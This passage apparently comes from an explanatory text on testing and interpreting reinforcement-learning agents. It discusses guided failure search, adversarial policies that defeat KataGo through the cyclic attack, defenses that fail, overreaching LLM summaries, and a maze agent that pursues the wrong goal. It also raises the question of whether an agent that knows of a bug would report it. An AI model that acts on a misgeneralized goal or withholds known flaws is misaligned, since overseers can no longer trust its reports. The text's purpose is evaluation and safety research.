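Generated images can also help a viewer choose between two explanations of a recorded decision. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) change a frame as little as possible until the agent would pick a different action. In one example, Pacman doesn't take the shortest path to a pill, either because it is avoiding a ghost or because it doesn't recognize the path. In the altered frame, the ghost is gone and Pacman would take the path, which suggests that it was avoiding the ghost. In their user study, people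 were best at identifying the strategies of different Pacman agents when they saw these images.

### Searching for failures

Developers can also search for an agent's failures directly. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) studied agents that fail so rarely that random testing is impractical. One agent, which had to keep a simulated humanoid on its feet, fell about once in 110,000 runs. A tester would need about 330,000 random runs for a 95% chance of seeing it fall, more than the 300,000 runs in the agent's entire training.

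A program could learn to predict which starting conditions lead to a fall, but it would need many examples of falls. Uesato and colleagues took these examples from earlier in training, when the agent fell more often. To test the finished agent, they drew many starting conditions at random, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted chance of a fall, and repeated this until the agent fell.

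| Agent | Failure | Median runs to find one, random testing | Median runs, guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car | Hits a wall | 1,000 | 5 |
| Simulated humanoid | Falls over | 110,000 | 33 |

The search can also give a failure rate if it uses the same kind of reweighting that Angell and colleagues used for harmful replies, and if it can reach every condition in which the agent might fail.

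Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method is insufficient if the finished agent fails in ways that earlier versions did not. The CoinRun agent probably does. Early in training it would mostly have died in front of buzzsaws and enemies, so the predictor would select levels full of them for testing. The search also picks from starting conditions the developers supply, so if those are all training levels, it can't reveal that the agent ignores the coin.

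Someone also has to define failure without relying on the agent's own values. *xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) does this by training a separate network to predict violations of safety rules. If the car hits a cyclist in the data, this network can learn that the situation is dangerous even though the car's Q-values don't reflect it. The summary is a graph whose nodes each represent a group of similar states and show its expected reward and risk. Developers can use the graph to decide where to attack the agent. In one test, an attack guided by it reduced an agent's safety by about 72% at an attack rate of 50%, and the researchers then added safeguards against the weaknesses it exposed. The risk estimates could be off by up to a third.

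### What happened to the Go programs

An agent that plays far better than any human can still have a fault that a targeted search will find. KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, learned by playing against itself. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a second program trained only to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. This program found the *cyclic attack*, in which KataGo builds a ring of stones around a small enemy group, doesn't recognize that the ring is in danger, and loses the whole ring.

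The attacking program won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo that examined 4,096 positions before each move. KataGo is already superhuman when it examines 64, and the attack could succeed even when it examined ten million. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Clips of KataGo's ordinary games would have given a viewer no reason to expect this. Clips chosen using KataGo's own value estimates would not have helped either, because those estimates are wrong about the ring of stones used in the attack.

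In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses against the cyclic attack. The first, which KataGo's developers had already adopted, was to start a small share of its practice games from positions that arise in the attack. The second was nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker and the attacker then learned to beat the new KataGo. The third replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, a different design for processing images.

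The first two defenses worked well against the attackers KataGo had trained against. After training on the special positions, it never lost to the original attacker, but new attackers still beat it.

| Defended version | New attack | Positions KataGo examined per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special positions, December 2023 | KataGo gives away two stones for no reason | 512 | 91% |
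| Special positions, May 2024 | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | A ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | A long ring, many stones open to capture | 512 | 81% |

The attack in the first row used 6% as much computation as training the version of KataGo it beat, and the one in the last row used less than 5%. Cyclic attacks also beat the vision transformer. The defenses made KataGo harder to beat when it examined many positions, but none removed the fault.

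These results show that a failed search for weaknesses can be poor evidence of safety. If a tester had tried only the original attacker on the defended KataGo, the attacker would have lost every game and KataGo would have looked safe. In three of the nine rounds of the arms race, the new attacker won relatively few games against the version of KataGo it was trained to beat, so the defense seemed to have finally worked. But the attacker from the last round beat every version. Tseng and colleagues think the three weaker attackers had gotten stuck during training.

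A search that finds no fault is good evidence that there is none only if it would probably have found one. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that her agent has a serious fault. If her search detects nine out of ten such faults and finds nothing, the chance drops to 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%. If it detects only one in ten, the chance is still 0.45 / 0.95, or about 47%. She can estimate the search's detection rate by planting faults in copies of the agent and counting how many it finds, though planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

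A fault that a search finds may not matter in ordinary use. Someone who practices against KataGo may never build the kind of position that defeats it. But the fault matters a great deal to someone who bets money on KataGo against strangers.

### Summaries in words

A written summary can cover far more of the recordings than five clips. Admoni and colleagues use fixed rules to convert every observation and action in 50 recorded episodes into a sentence such as "turn left". They give the whole log to a language model, which writes ten descriptions of the agent's behavior. They then measure how close each description is in meaning to the average of all ten and keep the fifth closest, because the closest tend to be too general and the furthest too specific.

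Six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning watched two-minute videos of the agents and wrote their own summaries. The model's summaries covered about 81% of the points the students made, and the students judged about 82% of the model's points correct, with half credit for partial matches in both cases. All six students rejected one statement, that an agent "frequently checks for walls". Both the model and the students described recorded runs in the usual environment, so their agreement doesn't show that the descriptions hold anywhere else.

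The wording can easily suggest that they do. In one test environment, the agent has to find a key and open a door. A sample summary of its behavior contains several statements that the log didn't support:

- It gives the agent's "primary goal" as finding a key and opening the door with it. The researchers' instructions to the model had already stated that the goal was to open the door.
- It attributes a limited range of vision to the agent and recommends expanding it. This agent could see everything in front of it. The instructions had suggested that it might see only part of the grid.
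- It refers to 70 episodes. The log contained 50, and 70 was the maximum number of steps in each.

The agent also failed to open the door in 7% of a larger set of episodes, so the log probably contained three or four failures. The only sign of them in the sample summary is the phrase "when successful".

Admoni and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo, which is now several generations old. A current model would be less likely to miscount the episodes, but it could still misidentify the agent's goal. If someone told it that the CoinRun agent was supposed to collect coins and gave it 50 training levels, "the agent seeks out the coin" would be a reasonable description of the log. Withholding the intended goal would at least show whether the model could infer it from the behavior. Readers can also look for counts, such as "it opened the door in 46 of 50 episodes," which describe what happened in the recordings.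 A statement like "it adapts well to its environment" is a prediction about situations the recordings may not include.

Readers seem to find the written version more convincing. In a study with 192 people, 75.5% preferred it to a HIGHLIGHTS video for understanding an agent's overall behavior. One participant called the text objective and said that interpreting the video was subjective, although the text was also an interpretation. When participants tried to identify the agent a summary described, accuracy did not differ significantly between the two formats on any of the three questions, but those who had read the text were significantly more confident on one of them.

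### Looking inside the network

If an agent's goal is stored in its network, a developer might be able to find it without waiting for the agent to misbehave. Mini and colleagues looked for the goal of the maze-solving mouse that had trained with cheese in the upper right corner. Eleven of the 128 channels in a layer about halfway through its network track the cheese.

To find out whether the network used these channels, researchers replaced the channels' values with those from another maze and checked whether the mouse's most likely move changed where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. The move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the mouse mainly through the location of the cheese.

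Langosco and colleagues had discovered the wrong goal before this analysis, by moving the cheese and watching where the mouse went, and Mini and colleagues chose the network for that reason. Looking inside the network first might have misled a developer. She would have found channels that track the cheese and affect the mouse's moves, and could have concluded that the mouse was after the cheese. To see that the corner also attracts the mouse, she would need mazes with the cheese away from the corner, and with those she could find this out just by watching where the mouse goes.

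Watching the mouse couldn't show whether it still registers the cheese in mazes where it may head for the corner. The analysis showed that it does, so its failure isn't just due to not seeing the cheese. The analysis also gave the researchers partial control over the mouse.

Editing one channel to send the mouse to a given square gave an average probability of 0.647 for each step along the way, and editing all eleven channels raised it to 0.695. Putting real cheese on the square worked better still, so other parts of the network must also respond to cheese. The activity patterns linked to the cheese and the corner each had an effect in only one direction. Subtracting the cheese pattern made the mouse less interested in the cheese, but adding more of it had no effect. Adding the corner pattern strengthened the pull of the corner, but subtracting it had no effect.

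Reading the policy first can work if the policy is simple enough. The decision tree in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* was short enough for a person to see that the agent hadn't learned the general task. The mouse's network has 3.5 million parameters, too many for anyone to read that way. GPT-OSS-20B, the language model that Arghal and colleagues tested in grids with keys and doors, has about 6,000 times as many.

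Arghal and colleagues also looked inside that model using *probes*, small programs trained to predict a fact from a network's internal activity. The probes roughly recovered the model's estimates of its own location and the goal's, along with several of the moves it was planning. This could help distinguish a different goal from a mistake. If the model walks away from the goal square while the probes indicate that it represents the goal as lying in the direction it is walking, it is probably mistaken about the location rather than pursuing something else. But a probe can also pick up information that the model doesn't use, so the result needs a check like the one Mini and colleagues made by replacing values.

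Even complete knowledge of an agent's beliefs wouldn't reveal what it is trying to do. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives the example of an agent trained with accurate labels to judge whether code is correct. It may learn to report whether the code is correct, or to report what a human engineer would conclude. Either would score perfectly in training. If a probe showed that the agent knew about a hidden bug, its developers still couldn't tell whether it would report the bug. They would have to test it on code with a flaw that an engineer would miss.
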